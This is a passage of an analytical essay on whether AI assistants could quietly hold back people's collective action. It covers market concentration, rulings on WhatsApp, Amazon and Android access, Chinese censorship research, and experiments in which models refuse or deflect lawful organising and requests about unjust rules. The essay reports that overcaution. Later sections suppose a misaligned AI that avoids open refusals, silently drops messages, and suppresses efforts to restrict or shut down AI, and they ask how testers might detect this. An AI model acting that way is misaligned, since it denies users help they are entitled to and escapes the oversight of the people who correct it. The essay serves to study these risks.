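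China is almost a separate market. DeepSeek received 73.2 per cent of Chinese visits to the seven assistants in September 2026, but Momentic leaves out the domestic assistants Doubao, Ernie and Qwen. Doubao and others like it are larger in China than any of the seven, so Chinese users may have a wider choice of brands than these figures suggest. That choice does less to protect them from government control, because every service offered to the public has to meet the same state requirements.

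A count of visits or sessions treats a one-line question the same as an afternoon's work by an agent. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* points out that people can use models more intensively without opening them more often, because newer models that reason at length write longer responses. If agents make more of people's arrangements, session counts will become a worse measure of how much people depend on AI.

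### Brands, models and clouds

The supply of AI assistants has three layers: the brand, the underlying model, and the data centres that run the model. The company that owns the brand may use a model made by another company, and the data centres are often rented from a cloud company. The misaligned-AI argument depends mainly on how few models there are.

Counting by model combines brands that run on the same company's models and splits brands that use several companies' models, such as Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot. Combining brands raises the index, while splitting them can lower it. If two assistants with shares a and b run entirely on the same company's models, the index rises by 2ab. For example, if an assistant with 15 per cent of a market adopted the models of a company that already had 25 per cent, the index would rise by 2 × 25 × 15 = 750 points, even though no user had changed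 brand.

Apple's arrangement with Google is the most important case of one company's assistant relying on another's model. In January 2026 the two companies announced a multi-year collaboration in which Apple would base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini. Those models were to power new features on Apple's devices, including a more personal Siri. Someone using that Siri would count towards Apple in a survey of brands but towards Google in a survey of underlying models.

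The companies also said that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and private servers. Apple therefore controls Siri's instructions and filters at the time of use, and Google could not suddenly add its own. But anything Google had trained into the model, deliberately or not, could reach Apple's users unless Apple's own training removed it. The arrangement therefore adds much more to the risk that many assistants share a fault than to the risk that one company can order changes to all of them.

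Many other businesses build products on models they did not make, usually paying for access through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's model. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's API business brings in about 45 per cent of its revenue. Counts of visits to Claude's website include none of that use.

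The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 per cent of businesses' spending on language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. In 2023, OpenAI had 50 per cent, Anthropic 12 and Google 7. The three companies' combined share rose from 69 to 88 per cent. Their contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration rose only from about 2,690 to 2,770, because OpenAI's share fell by almost half. These estimates are a year old, and cheap models with downloadable weights may have taken some of the business since.

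Concentration is lower among cloud companies. Synergy Research Group put Amazon at 29 per cent of worldwide cloud spending in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft at 20 per cent and Google at 13 per cent. Those three shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 1,410, before adding much smaller companies. These figures cover all cloud services, and the market for running large AI models may be more concentrated.

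The big AI developers have become less dependent on any one cloud provider. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive provider until January 2025, but by the end of that year OpenAI had also signed large contracts with Oracle and Amazon. Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A cloud company rents out the computers and does not normally write the assistant's instructions, so it could cut off an assistant more easily than it could remove one invitation from sixty digests.

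Since 2024, concentration has fallen among assistant brands, though on the web it has edged up again since spring 2026. Among suppliers of models to businesses, it changed little up to the end of 2025, and arrangements like Apple's increase it. Google needs the closest watching because it owns a phone operating system, a search engine, an assistant, the models they use and a cloud service. Its share of any one layer therefore understates how many of a person's alternatives depend on it.

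## Who decides which assistants may reach messages, shops and phones

Mr Pike could replace the assistant that filed Joan's invitation under building notices. He can install a rival on an Android phone in a minute, but it can't yet do many of the things Google's Gemini can, such as carry out tasks inside other apps. The rival may also need access to his messaging service and the shops he uses, and their owners can refuse. His freedom to change assistants therefore depends partly on Google, the messaging service and the shops.

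In 2026 two refusals of this kind led to rulings, one in Brussels and one in California. AI companies won both, though neither ruling is final.

### WhatsApp's ban and the order to lift it

Companies exchange messages with WhatsApp users through an interface, the WhatsApp for Business API, which Meta opened to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. AI companies used it to offer assistants that people could message as contacts. Luzia arrived in April 2023, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. Meta charged nothing for the assistants' replies from November 2024, according to *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, a legal scholar's analysis of the European Commission's full decision (Schrepel, 2026).

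On 15 October 2025 Meta barred rival general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's business interface, leaving only Meta AI. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to those already using the interface. Italy's competition authority imposed interim measures in December, according to the European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026). In February the Commission warned that it might do the same for the rest of the European Economic Area. Meta then replaced the ban with a fee of 4.9 to 13.23 euro cents a message, depending on the recipient's country. An assistant that sent someone 20 replies a day would owe Meta between €29 and €79 a month for that user.

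On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access within five working days on the old terms, free of charge. The order lasts until the investigation ends or, at the latest, until June 2029 (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*).

To impose interim measures, the Commission had to find that Meta had broken competition law "at first sight" and that waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm. It found that Meta had dominated consumer messaging in the area since at least January 2023, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). Small assistants could still challenge large ones, but a company shut out now would lose users and data that a ruling several years later could not give back. The Commission rejected Meta's arguments that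 rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out, and that the fee had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, which summarises the full text published in October.

The Commission did not have to prove that rivals could not manage without WhatsApp. Under a 1998 judgment known as *Bronner*, a dominant company can usually refuse to share its infrastructure unless rivals have no possible substitute for it, but in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice made an exception for infrastructure that a company had developed for others to use. Schrepel found that the WhatsApp decision was the Commission's first to rely on this exception. The decision states that "access does not need to be indispensable" and treats the fee as equivalent to a refusal. In *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants?*,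 the law firm Steptoe had expected the main case to depend on whether access was indispensable. The published reasoning makes that less likely, unless the EU's courts reject it.

If the exception makes it hard for a company to close an interface it has opened, the owner of the next messaging service may decide never to open one.

As The Straits Times reports in *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026), Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidised by the many European companies that pay" and complained that it let OpenAI and other giants use a paid product for nothing. Meta has a point about the price, since Schrepel found no earlier Commission order under the same treaty article that set a price of zero. The decision also leaves open what fee would be lawful. But small companies such as Luzia would have had to pay the fee too, and they can afford it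 less easily than OpenAI. Meta appealed in August, according to Ferrari and Hirst's *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* (2026). A 2001 case may encourage Meta, because the court suspended similar measures against the company IMS Health within months and the Commission eventually withdrew them.

The Commission issued its previous order of this kind, against the chipmaker Broadcom, on 16 October 2019, according to a note written at the time, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *A first in 20 years* (2019). Ribera gave the correct year, but the Commission's press release said 2009. Clubic's *Trop c'est trop, l'UE ordonne à WhatsApp de s'ouvrir aux IA tierces* (2026) calls the new order the first in 17 years, which is consistent with the 2009 date.

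The case shows that the owner of a messaging service can remove every rival assistant by changing the service's terms. It is weaker evidence about coordination, because the interface connects people with businesses rather than with each other. During the ban, Joan could still message her neighbours on WhatsApp and open ChatGPT in its own app. Meta also announced the ban, so users didn't have to work out why an assistant had stopped replying.

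### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent that can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), when someone asks the agent to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. All contact with Amazon comes from the user's browser, not from Perplexity's servers.

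Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to give the agent an identifying label, called a user-agent string, that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is still going on. It would have barred the agent from Amazon's site, but stays during the appeal kept it from taking effect, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who’s Really at the Keyboard?*

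The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction on 4 August. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that "whoever" means a person. They reasoned that the agent was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user had accessed Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for browsing with an AI. In September the court let the ruling stand.

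At this stage the judges had to decide only whether Amazon was likely to win under these two laws, and the case has gone back to the district court. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges' warning that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. Eric Goldman, who hosts the blog, asks in comments below McCarthy's post whether Amazon might now pursue the users themselves.

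An earlier dispute suggests that a company can win on the anti-hacking law and still lose under a platform's user agreement. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public profiles from LinkedIn was not unauthorised access. The district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban.

Amazon also has no duty to make its site work for agents. It can detect automated visitors and limit how fast they load pages, as Ropes & Gray recommends to website owners. The Ninth Circuit took away only one of Amazon's ways to block an agent, whereas the Commission required Meta to give assistants access.

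Perplexity won largely because of how it built the agent. Ropes & Gray warn that courts may treat an agent differently if it contacts other companies' servers directly from its provider's data centre. An agent that rearranges sixty people's calendars while their laptops are closed would probably have to work that way. The ruling may therefore give the least protection to the agents most useful for organising.

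### Why a platform would turn agents away

A large online shop may refuse to serve an agent even when the agent is ready to buy. The shop also earns money from people looking at its pages, where it can show them advertisements and its own recommendations, and an agent may ignore both.

Suppose a shop earns a commission *c* on each order and a further amount *a* in advertising when a person places the order by hand. If the shop admits agents, it earns *c* on each of their orders. If it bars them, a share *q* of their users come back and shop by hand, and the rest go elsewhere. Barring agents pays better when

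q(c + a) > c, or q > c/(c + a).

With a commission of $3 and advertising worth $2, the shop should bar agents if more than 60 per cent of their users would come back. A small shop with many competitors would lose most of them and has to let the agents in. A shop that people find hard to replace can afford to refuse. (The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out any extra orders that agents might bring.)

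The same reasoning applies more strongly to messaging, because people cannot easily leave a service that all their friends use. The services with the fewest substitutes, which are the most likely chokepoints, therefore have the least commercial reason to let outside agents in. Meta had a further reason to exclude rival assistants if it expected WhatsApp's users to adopt Meta AI once the rivals were gone, which Ribera said seemed to be its plan.

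Platforms can also have good reasons to refuse access. A badly made agent may overload a site or follow instructions that a fraudster has hidden on a page, as some did in Microsoft's simulated market. Goldman accepts that website owners need a right to block hostile visitors, but he expects them to claim a broader right than they need.

### What open protocols leave to the owner

A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging information between programs. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 so developers would not have to write a separate connection between every assistant and every service. The owner of a calendar, for instance, can run a server that lists "tools", such as finding a free hour or adding an event. Any assistant that follows the protocol can then read the list and ask to use the tools.

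Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from April 2025, does something similar for agents that deal with one another. Each agent publishes a card that describes its skills and how to contact it, and other agents can send it tasks. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records to prove that a person authorised a purchase. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets an agent complete an order through a shop's own checkout system.

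| Standard | What it makes easier | What the owner of the service still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Using a service's tools and data | Whether to offer any tools, which ones, and to whom |
| Agent2Agent | Finding other agents and giving them tasks | Whether to have an agent, and whose requests it accepts |
| Agent payment standards | Proving the user's consent and paying | Whether to take orders from agents, and from which ones |

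In Rothschild and colleagues' terms, these standards help with unscripted communication but do not make it unrestricted. A mail company could follow the Model Context Protocol perfectly and offer tools for reading and replying to messages, but none for writing to sixty people at once. It would have a legitimate reason, since spammers could abuse such a tool. Joan's agent could then not send the invitation, though it could help with everything else.

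Standards can make exclusion easier. Once agents carry reliable proof of who made them and whom they act for, a shop can admit trustworthy agents with more confidence, but it can also refuse every agent from a particular company. Perplexity avoided such a block by leaving its agent unlabelled. If shops start to require signed identification, they will be able to turn away unlabelled agents easily, without going to court.

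### Android phones in the European Union

An assistant on a phone relies on the operating system to let it listen for its name, see the screen and act in other apps. About 60 per cent of mobile users in the EU use Android, and the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* states that many important functions are available almost exclusively to Gemini.

On 16 July 2026 the Commission told Google how to change this. It acted under the Digital Markets Act, which places duties on very large platforms, called gatekeepers. One of these duties is to give other companies free and effective access to the features that Google's own services use on Android. (The Act also covers WhatsApp, but Steptoe explains that none of its listed duties fitted the dispute over assistants.)

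The decision covers 11 features. A rival assistant will be able to respond to a spoken wake word, read what is on the screen if the user consents, and carry out tasks such as sending a message or scheduling a meeting. At the end of 2026, rival assistants do not yet have equal access on Android. Google must provide most of it in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time, which would make it easier to use different assistants for different tasks.

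The owners of other apps keep some control. A rival assistant can search an app's stored data or use the app's built-in commands only if both the developer and the user have agreed, so a messaging company could refuse. But the assistant may also be able to use screen automation, opening the app in a hidden window and operating it as a person would.

Google also keeps some control over rival assistants' access. It may limit five features, including screen automation and access to apps' stored data, to assistants that meet standards of privacy, security and integrity. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that these are almost exactly the features a competitor needs most. Google or a body it approves will certify the competitors, and Google will choose who hears their appeals. Google may also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could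 seriously harm users. Some conditions, such as being "adequately hardened" against the risks of agents, are vague, which makes it hard for the Commission to check whether Google applies them fairly.

An assistant that can read a screen and operate every app could do great damage if misused, so a test makes sense. Letting Google run the test is harder to defend. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission said that a gatekeeper could not decide at its own discretion who benefits from access. The new rules do limit Google's discretion. The criteria must be objective and non-discriminatory, independent bodies will take part in certification, and each assessment must finish within four weeks. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027, which should give a first indication of how strict it intends to be.

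Companies can also respond by withholding features. In June 2026 Apple blamed the Act for delaying its new AI version of Siri in the EU, but the EU rejected that explanation.

### Whether open access disperses power

If all these measures work, Mr Pike will be able to give one assistant access to his messages, calendar and shopping. Its provider could then combine facts about him that are now divided among several companies.

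WhatsApp encrypts personal messages so that Meta cannot read them on the way, but the phone has to decrypt them before Mr Pike can read them. An assistant with access to his screen therefore has access to the text too. By opening the phone to more assistants, the Commission may let their providers see private messages that the messaging company itself cannot. The messaging company would still control delivery, so either it or the assistant's provider could hold up Joan's invitation.

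The companies most likely to benefit are already large. Three of them supply the assistants that most people use. Some also wrote the leading protocols, although Anthropic and Google have since handed theirs to the non-profit Linux Foundation. Meta was serving its own interests when it complained about free access for OpenAI, but it correctly identified one of the main winners.

A platform that reserves the best functions for its own assistant controls both the service and the assistant, and users can escape that control only by leaving the service. Under open access, they can replace the assistant and keep their contacts. Open access also gives small companies a chance they would not otherwise have, as it did for Luzia on WhatsApp. It would do the same for the agent advocates that Kapoor and colleagues propose, which could hardly work on a phone that allowed only Gemini.

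So the argument is right about where power goes first, but wrong that the outcome is settled. Open access disperses power only if people can change assistants. Kapoor and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be everything the old assistant has learned about its user. The Android measures do little about this, since none of the 11 features requires one assistant to pass that knowledge to another.

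Switching to another brand of assistant may also leave the user with the same underlying model. The Commission's measures guarantee rivals equal use of the Gemini models that come installed on Android phones. Rivals can install their own models instead, on the same conditions as Google, but a small company may prefer to use Gemini because it doesn't have to pay to develop it. Mr Pike could then replace Google's assistant with a competitor's and still have a Google model summarise Joan's invitation.

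## Whether AI systems can recognise and hold back collective action

To hold back Joan's invitation, the model behind Mr Pike's new assistant would first have to distinguish it from his other mail, including complaints about the landlord that don't call for any action. The fourth step of the argument about a misaligned AI assumes that models can make this distinction and act on it. Censors in China have made a similar distinction for years, at great expense. Language models can now do so cheaply, at least in simple cases, and some of them refuse to help people organise more often than they refuse to help people complain. But they mostly refuse openly, and no experiment so far suggests that they refuse for purposes of their own.

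### What Chinese censors removed

Censors may be trying to remove criticism of the state, or they may be trying to remove whatever could lead people to act together, even if it criticises nobody. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, tested both theories on Chinese social media. Censors there mostly read posts by hand after publication, so a fast enough program could copy a post before they reached it. The researchers copied posts from 1,382 websites in the first half of 2011 and checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. The censors had removed about 13 per cent, usually within a day.

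King and colleagues traced 87 bursts of online discussion to the events that set them off. For each burst, they subtracted the percentage of posts removed at other times from the percentage removed during the burst. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for events with collective-action potential, such as riots or the arrest of the dissident artist Ai Weiwei. It averaged −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. During three of the collective-action events, the censors removed about 80 per cent of both the posts that criticised the state and those that supported it. On three policy topics, including the one-child policy, they removed about 10 per cent of each.

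Some of the removed posts had nothing to do with politics. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation sent crowds in Zhejiang province out to buy salt, and the censors removed many posts about it. They also deleted a post about a bombing in Fuzhou that condemned the bomber and praised the government. (Two other subjects were heavily censored at all times: pornography, and criticism of the censors.)

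This method could not detect posts that a website had stopped before they appeared. So for *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) ran an experiment in which they opened accounts on 100 social media sites, wrote 1,200 posts by hand and randomly assigned which kind of post each account would submit. Posts about a current collective-action event were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be censored, depending on the event. Whether a post supported or opposed the government made almost no difference.

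Computers contributed very little to recognising collective action on Chinese social media. Two thirds of the sites that King and colleagues tested automatically held some posts for review, apparently by matching keywords, and this caught 40 per cent of everything the team submitted. But the keywords barely separated collective action from other subjects, and if anything they caught more posts that favoured the government, so people had to correct the mistakes. When the team set up its own social media site to learn how the software worked, it was advised to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users. The team estimated from this that Chinese internet companies employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors.

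King and colleagues think even these censors probably used a shortcut and asked whether a post was about a dangerous event, because readers would have disagreed too often about whether a particular post could bring people together. An assistant would need to make that harder judgement to remove only Joan's invitation and leave her neighbours' other messages about the rent alone.

Later researchers have questioned how much criticism the censors tolerated. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many posts in the 2013 sample appeared while the government was asking the public to criticise its proposals. It would be odd to ask for criticism and then delete it, so the survival of those posts is weak evidence that censors tolerate unsolicited criticism. Gueorguiev and Malesky recommend a more cautious version of the theory, which seems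 right. *Dilemma of Criticism* cites work by Tai, who argued that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy.

Another objection is that the author matters more than the text. Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, studied leaked documents from a social media company to learn which users it reported to the government, and found that the company often cared less about what people posted than about who they were. The study concerned reporting users rather than deleting posts, so King and colleagues could still be right about deletion. But singling out senders would also be easier for an AI intermediary. If it knew which three tenants the others usually followed, it could delay everything those three sent without needing to understand any of it.

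Targeting the right posts was also not enough to prevent collective action. China's censorship system had hundreds of thousands of people working in it, yet *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (Qin, Strömberg and Wu, 2017) found millions of posts about protests among 13.2 billion on Sina Weibo, the country's largest microblogging site. *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (2024), by the same three economists, reported that social media had a sizeable effect on the spread of protests and strikes between cities from 2009 to 2017, despite strict censorship.

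### An experiment on ten models

Those censors could act only after somebody had written a post, but a language model can interfere earlier by declining to help write it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested which political requests models decline. It covered four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two small models with downloadable weights.

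They wrote 216 political requests, all from an ordinary citizen who wanted to do something lawful and peaceful. The requests covered 18 topics, such as pension reform, and varied in three ways:

- *Collective-action potential.* The citizen wanted either to organise other people, for example in a petition, strike or boycott, or to research and write something alone.
- *Political direction.* The citizen either supported or opposed the government's policy.
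- *Place.* The pension request, for instance, named Chengdu and Xi'an in one version, Paris and Toulouse in another, and the invented towns of Ashford and Northgate in a third.

This gives 18 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 216. Within each set of three places, only the names of the cities and the government changed. The organising requests were the same length as the solitary ones, so length could not explain any difference in how a model responded to them.

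In the Chinese models, organising raised the refusal rate from 23.6 to 53.7 per cent when the citizen supported the government, and from 41.7 to 65.7 per cent when the citizen opposed it. The models were therefore more likely to refuse someone who wanted to organise a rally in favour of a policy than someone who wanted to write against it on their own. On average, organising added 27 points to the refusal rate and opposing the government added 15. King and colleagues found the same order of priorities among human censors, although the models were less tolerant of criticism.

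The table shows the percentage of English-language requests that each group of models refused.

| Models | Acting alone | Organising others | In China | In a foreign democracy | In an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 32.6 | 59.7 | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American | 0.5 | 15.0 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Two small open-weight | 5.6 | 48.6 | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

The location in a request affected refusals even more than whether the request involved organising. The Chinese models refused 86 per cent of requests about China and 24 per cent of otherwise identical requests about somewhere else. Kimi, for example, offered a practical framework for a petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it told the user that citizens could express their opinions "in accordance with the law" and pointed to official channels.

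Liu and colleagues added twelve non-political requests, such as a book drive for a public library. Assistants refused to help organise such activities only 8 percentage points more often than they refused to write about them. So most of the effect is specific to political organising.

China's rules for AI services, which single out the capacity for social mobilisation, are an obvious explanation, but the experiment can't confirm it because Chinese and American models also differ in their training data and in much else. Liu and colleagues also compared the two countries' models directly, using a separate set of harmful requests, half of them political. The Chinese models' extra reluctance was 18.4 points greater on the political half. But with only eight models there are 70 ways to label four of them "Chinese", and 17 of the 70 give a difference at least that large (p = 0.243). The difference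 also disappears if GPT-4o and Gemini are left out. The study therefore doesn't establish that Chinese models in general are unusually political in what they refuse. Its better evidence comes from comparisons within each model, where changing one detail of a request changed the answer.

### Requests that American models refused

An American model would have helped Joan. The four American models in the experiment did not refuse any of the requests about foreign democracies, including one set in London and Manchester.

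Liu and colleagues report averages, but their figures imply that the American models refused about 45 per cent of requests to organise something in China and at most one of the 288 requests elsewhere. The models refused roughly two thirds of requests to organise against the Chinese government and a quarter of requests to organise in its favour. They almost never refused people who wanted to write something on their own.

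No Chinese regulator approves these models for use in America, so there must be another reason they hold back. It may be to protect the user, since a person who organises a protest in Beijing could go to prison. It may instead be that the models were trained on text already shaped by Chinese censorship, as Ball and Hackemann suggested of Western models that hold back in Simplified Chinese. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a Chinese organiser who switched from DeepSeek to an American rival would still fail to get help with many requests, most often when opposing the government.

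The two open-weight models, Meta's Llama and a small version of Alibaba's Qwen, had the largest gap between organising and acting alone. It averaged 43 points, but the published average does not show how much each model contributed. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the restrictions they found were in the models' weights or in filters on the developers' services. Only restrictions in the weights would spread to other products built on the same model.

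### Telling the difference and acting on it

A model might refuse a request to criticise the government because it confuses criticism with organising. To check this, Liu and colleagues gave the Chinese models the same requests in Chinese and asked them only to label how much collective-action potential each one had. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi labelled every request, and correctly marked political criticism as non-mobilising 95.2 per cent of the time. Doubao declined at least once to label each of the 36 requests to organise something political in China, and it declined no others, which suggests that it recognised them.

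So the models can tell the difference but still refuse many people who only want to criticise. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may be overcautious because the rules are vague and the penalty is worse for allowing too much than for blocking too much. They also consider that the refusals may be a side effect of training against other kinds of harm, or may come from state media in the training data.

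The labelling test matters more to the chokepoint argument than the refusals do. In 2013 King and colleagues wrote that no known statistical or machine-learning technique came near the accuracy of China's human censors. A filter that accurate needed tens of thousands of human readers, which most companies could not employ and no AI system could have used secretly. A model that already reads someone's mail to summarise it can label each message with almost no extra computation.

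The test was easy, though. The requests to organise explicitly mentioned recruiting people to act at the same time, and the other requests stressed that the citizen was working alone. Joan might just write, "Thursday at seven, mine? Four so far." A model would have to work out from earlier messages that this was about rent rather than a birthday. Newer models may well be able to do this, but Liu and colleagues did not test anything like it.

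Errors also add up quickly when organising is rare. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is an attempt to organise, that a filter catches all of these, and that it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest. The proportion of flagged messages that really are attempts to organise is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × f).

If f is 4.8 per cent, the error rate in the labelling test, only about 2 per cent of flagged messages would be real, so the filter would hold back about 48 innocent messages for every real one. Most mail is much easier to classify than political criticism, so the true error rate would probably be far lower. At 0.1 per cent, half of the flagged messages would be real. A filter could therefore be accurate enough to stop most organising and still cause many puzzling delays to ordinary messages, such as party invitations and plans for football practice.

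### Answers that miss the point

When Liu and colleagues repeated the whole experiment on the Chinese models in Chinese, organising raised refusals by 29 points, almost exactly as in English. The difference between China and other places shrank by about 42 points. Part of the reason is that the models more often deflected, meaning that they gave an answer that did not help without saying that they were declining. They sent people to official channels, for example, or qualified their advice so heavily that it was of little use. Deflections made up 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese and 2 per cent in English. (AI reviewers sorted the Chinese answers, and Liu and colleagues still call this part preliminary.)

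Deflection is the closest thing in this experiment to the hidden interference that the misaligned-AI argument depends on. A citizen who asks for a petition plan and receives a description of the local complaints office may think this is the best the assistant can do. But he can see that the answer contains no plan, and he can try again. Rewording a refused political request often produced the help, and the strictest models were not the hardest to get around, so these refusals mostly delay people rather than stop them.

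Deflection is also common outside Chinese politics. Joan's meeting is lawful, but if the tenants then decide to withhold the increase, they may be breaking their leases. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied how models respond to requests for help getting around rules that do not deserve to be obeyed. They used a language model to write 1,290 requests about the rules of governments, employers, landlords, schools and other authorities. In most, the rule was plainly unjust or absurd, came from someone with no right to impose it, or should have had an exception. They kept only cases in which a moderate, impartial person would see the problem at once.

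The researchers put the requests to 18 versions of models from seven developers. In 75.4 per cent of 19,430 responses about bad rules, the models did not give the requested help. This figure includes deflections, in which the model offered sympathy, general information or a legal alternative but left the user unable to do what they had asked about. The models distinguished somewhat between good and bad rules, helping people evade bad ones 24.6 per cent of the time and good ones 4.2 per cent. Even without the requests that called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, the models failed to help in 59.6 per cent of cases.

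The models often identified what was wrong with the rule, discussing whether it deserved to be obeyed in 57.5 per cent of the cases about bad rules. More than half of the unhelpful answers included such a discussion. Human checkers thought the judging model counted these too generously, so the true share is probably lower. Even so, the result resembles that of the labelling test, in that a model can make a distinction and then ignore it when deciding whether to help.

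Results differed greatly between developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models helped in at most about a tenth of the bad-rule cases, while Grok 4 helped in 58 per cent. Grok 4 also helped people evade a third of the good rules, so it was more permissive but not much better at telling bad rules from good ones. These differences benefit people who use more than one assistant.

Pattison and colleagues say people used to share advice about bad rules on public forums, where others could find it later. They worry that if people now ask an assistant in private, the forums will stop growing and the assistant may not pass on the advice already there. This could plausibly reduce collective action without any censorship. A tenant who reads a forum learns how to challenge a fee, and also that two hundred other people have been charged it. In a private chat, even a helpful assistant would tell her only how to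 challenge it.

But most of their requests were about one person evading one rule, and they deliberately left out requests to draft a complaint or challenge a rule through legitimate channels. The 75.4 per cent therefore does not estimate how often a model would refuse to help a union organise. For lawful organising outside China, Liu and colleagues' figure of zero for the American models is the better guide.

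### From answering requests to handling other people's messages

In both experiments, models responded directly to the user who made the request. Neither experiment tested how models summarise, rank or deliver one person's invitation to another, which is where Joan's meeting failed. It is unclear whether a model that refuses to write a strike leaflet would also leave the strike's date out of a summary. It might not, because training a model to refuse requests does not obviously teach it to edit someone else's text.

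The Habermolt discussions gave some evidence that models change what people say when writing on their behalf. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were unusually alike, and joint statements that named an actor or a deadline tended to represent participants less well. A system that learned to prefer the most representative wording might therefore drop the details that make a plan work, even without a political purpose. Neither result shows that a model treats calls to act differently from other messages, which selective blocking would require.

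A fairly simple experiment could show whether AI assistants hold back collective action. Researchers could write pairs of invitations that differ only in their purpose, such as a tenants' meeting about withholding rent and one about a garden party. Both would give the same time and place and say that four households had promised to come. Assistants would then draft, summarise and rank the invitations, and the researchers would count how often each detail was kept. An assistant that left the four households out of 20 per cent of its summaries in both cases would just be dropping details regardless of subject. If it left them out 40 per cent of the time for the rent meeting and 20 per cent for the garden party, it would be holding back collective action, even though each summary looked reasonable on its own.

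Such a result would still not show what caused it. It could come from a government's instructions, a cautious developer or a badly chosen training set, the kinds of explanation Liu and colleagues consider for the refusals they found. An AI with aims of its own would probably behave differently from the models tested so far. It would have reason to avoid open refusals, because people who are openly refused know to look for help elsewhere. It would also have no particular reason to treat Chengdu differently from Toulouse. It would have most to gain from holding back efforts to restrict or shut down AI systems, wherever they started, and Liu and colleagues' 18 topics did not include any such efforts.

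## Whether selective blocking would be noticed

When an assistant silently holds messages back, people can't look for a way around the block until somebody discovers it. The fifth step of the argument about a misaligned AI assumes that nobody would discover it in time. Research on censorship suggests that ordinary users often don't notice, or don't care enough to find out. Outside testers are much better at detecting blocking, at least when it treats many people alike. Blocking that affected only a few people's messages could last much longer, because the published tests mostly examine what a chatbot tells the person asking and rarely follow a message to its recipient.

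### Why users might miss it

In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts distinguishes censorship that frightens people from censorship that inconveniences them, which she calls friction. A threat works only if people know about it, and it may make them angry, whereas friction works even when people don't notice it. If a page loads slowly, or a search engine puts it on the fourth screen of results, the reader can't tell whether a censor is responsible. Most readers were only mildly interested, so they do something else. In Roberts's account, the Chinese government relies heavily on friction to manage the general public and saves most of its threats for people such as journalists and activists.

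Users of AI assistants would find it at least as hard to tell a block from a fault. Every summary leaves something out, so a missing date gives Mr Pike no reason to be suspicious.

The closest precedent for silently blocking private messages is WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. In *One App, Two Systems*, Ruan, Knockel and colleagues (2016), of the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, found that WeChat dropped messages containing certain keywords without telling the sender or the recipient. WeChat had previously notified users when it blocked something. It also blocked more keywords in group chats than in chats between two people, as one would expect from a censor worried about collective action. WeChat was matching keywords under Chinese rules, so this isn't evidence about what an AI would want to do, but it shows that a very popular service can deliberately drop some messages while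 otherwise working normally.

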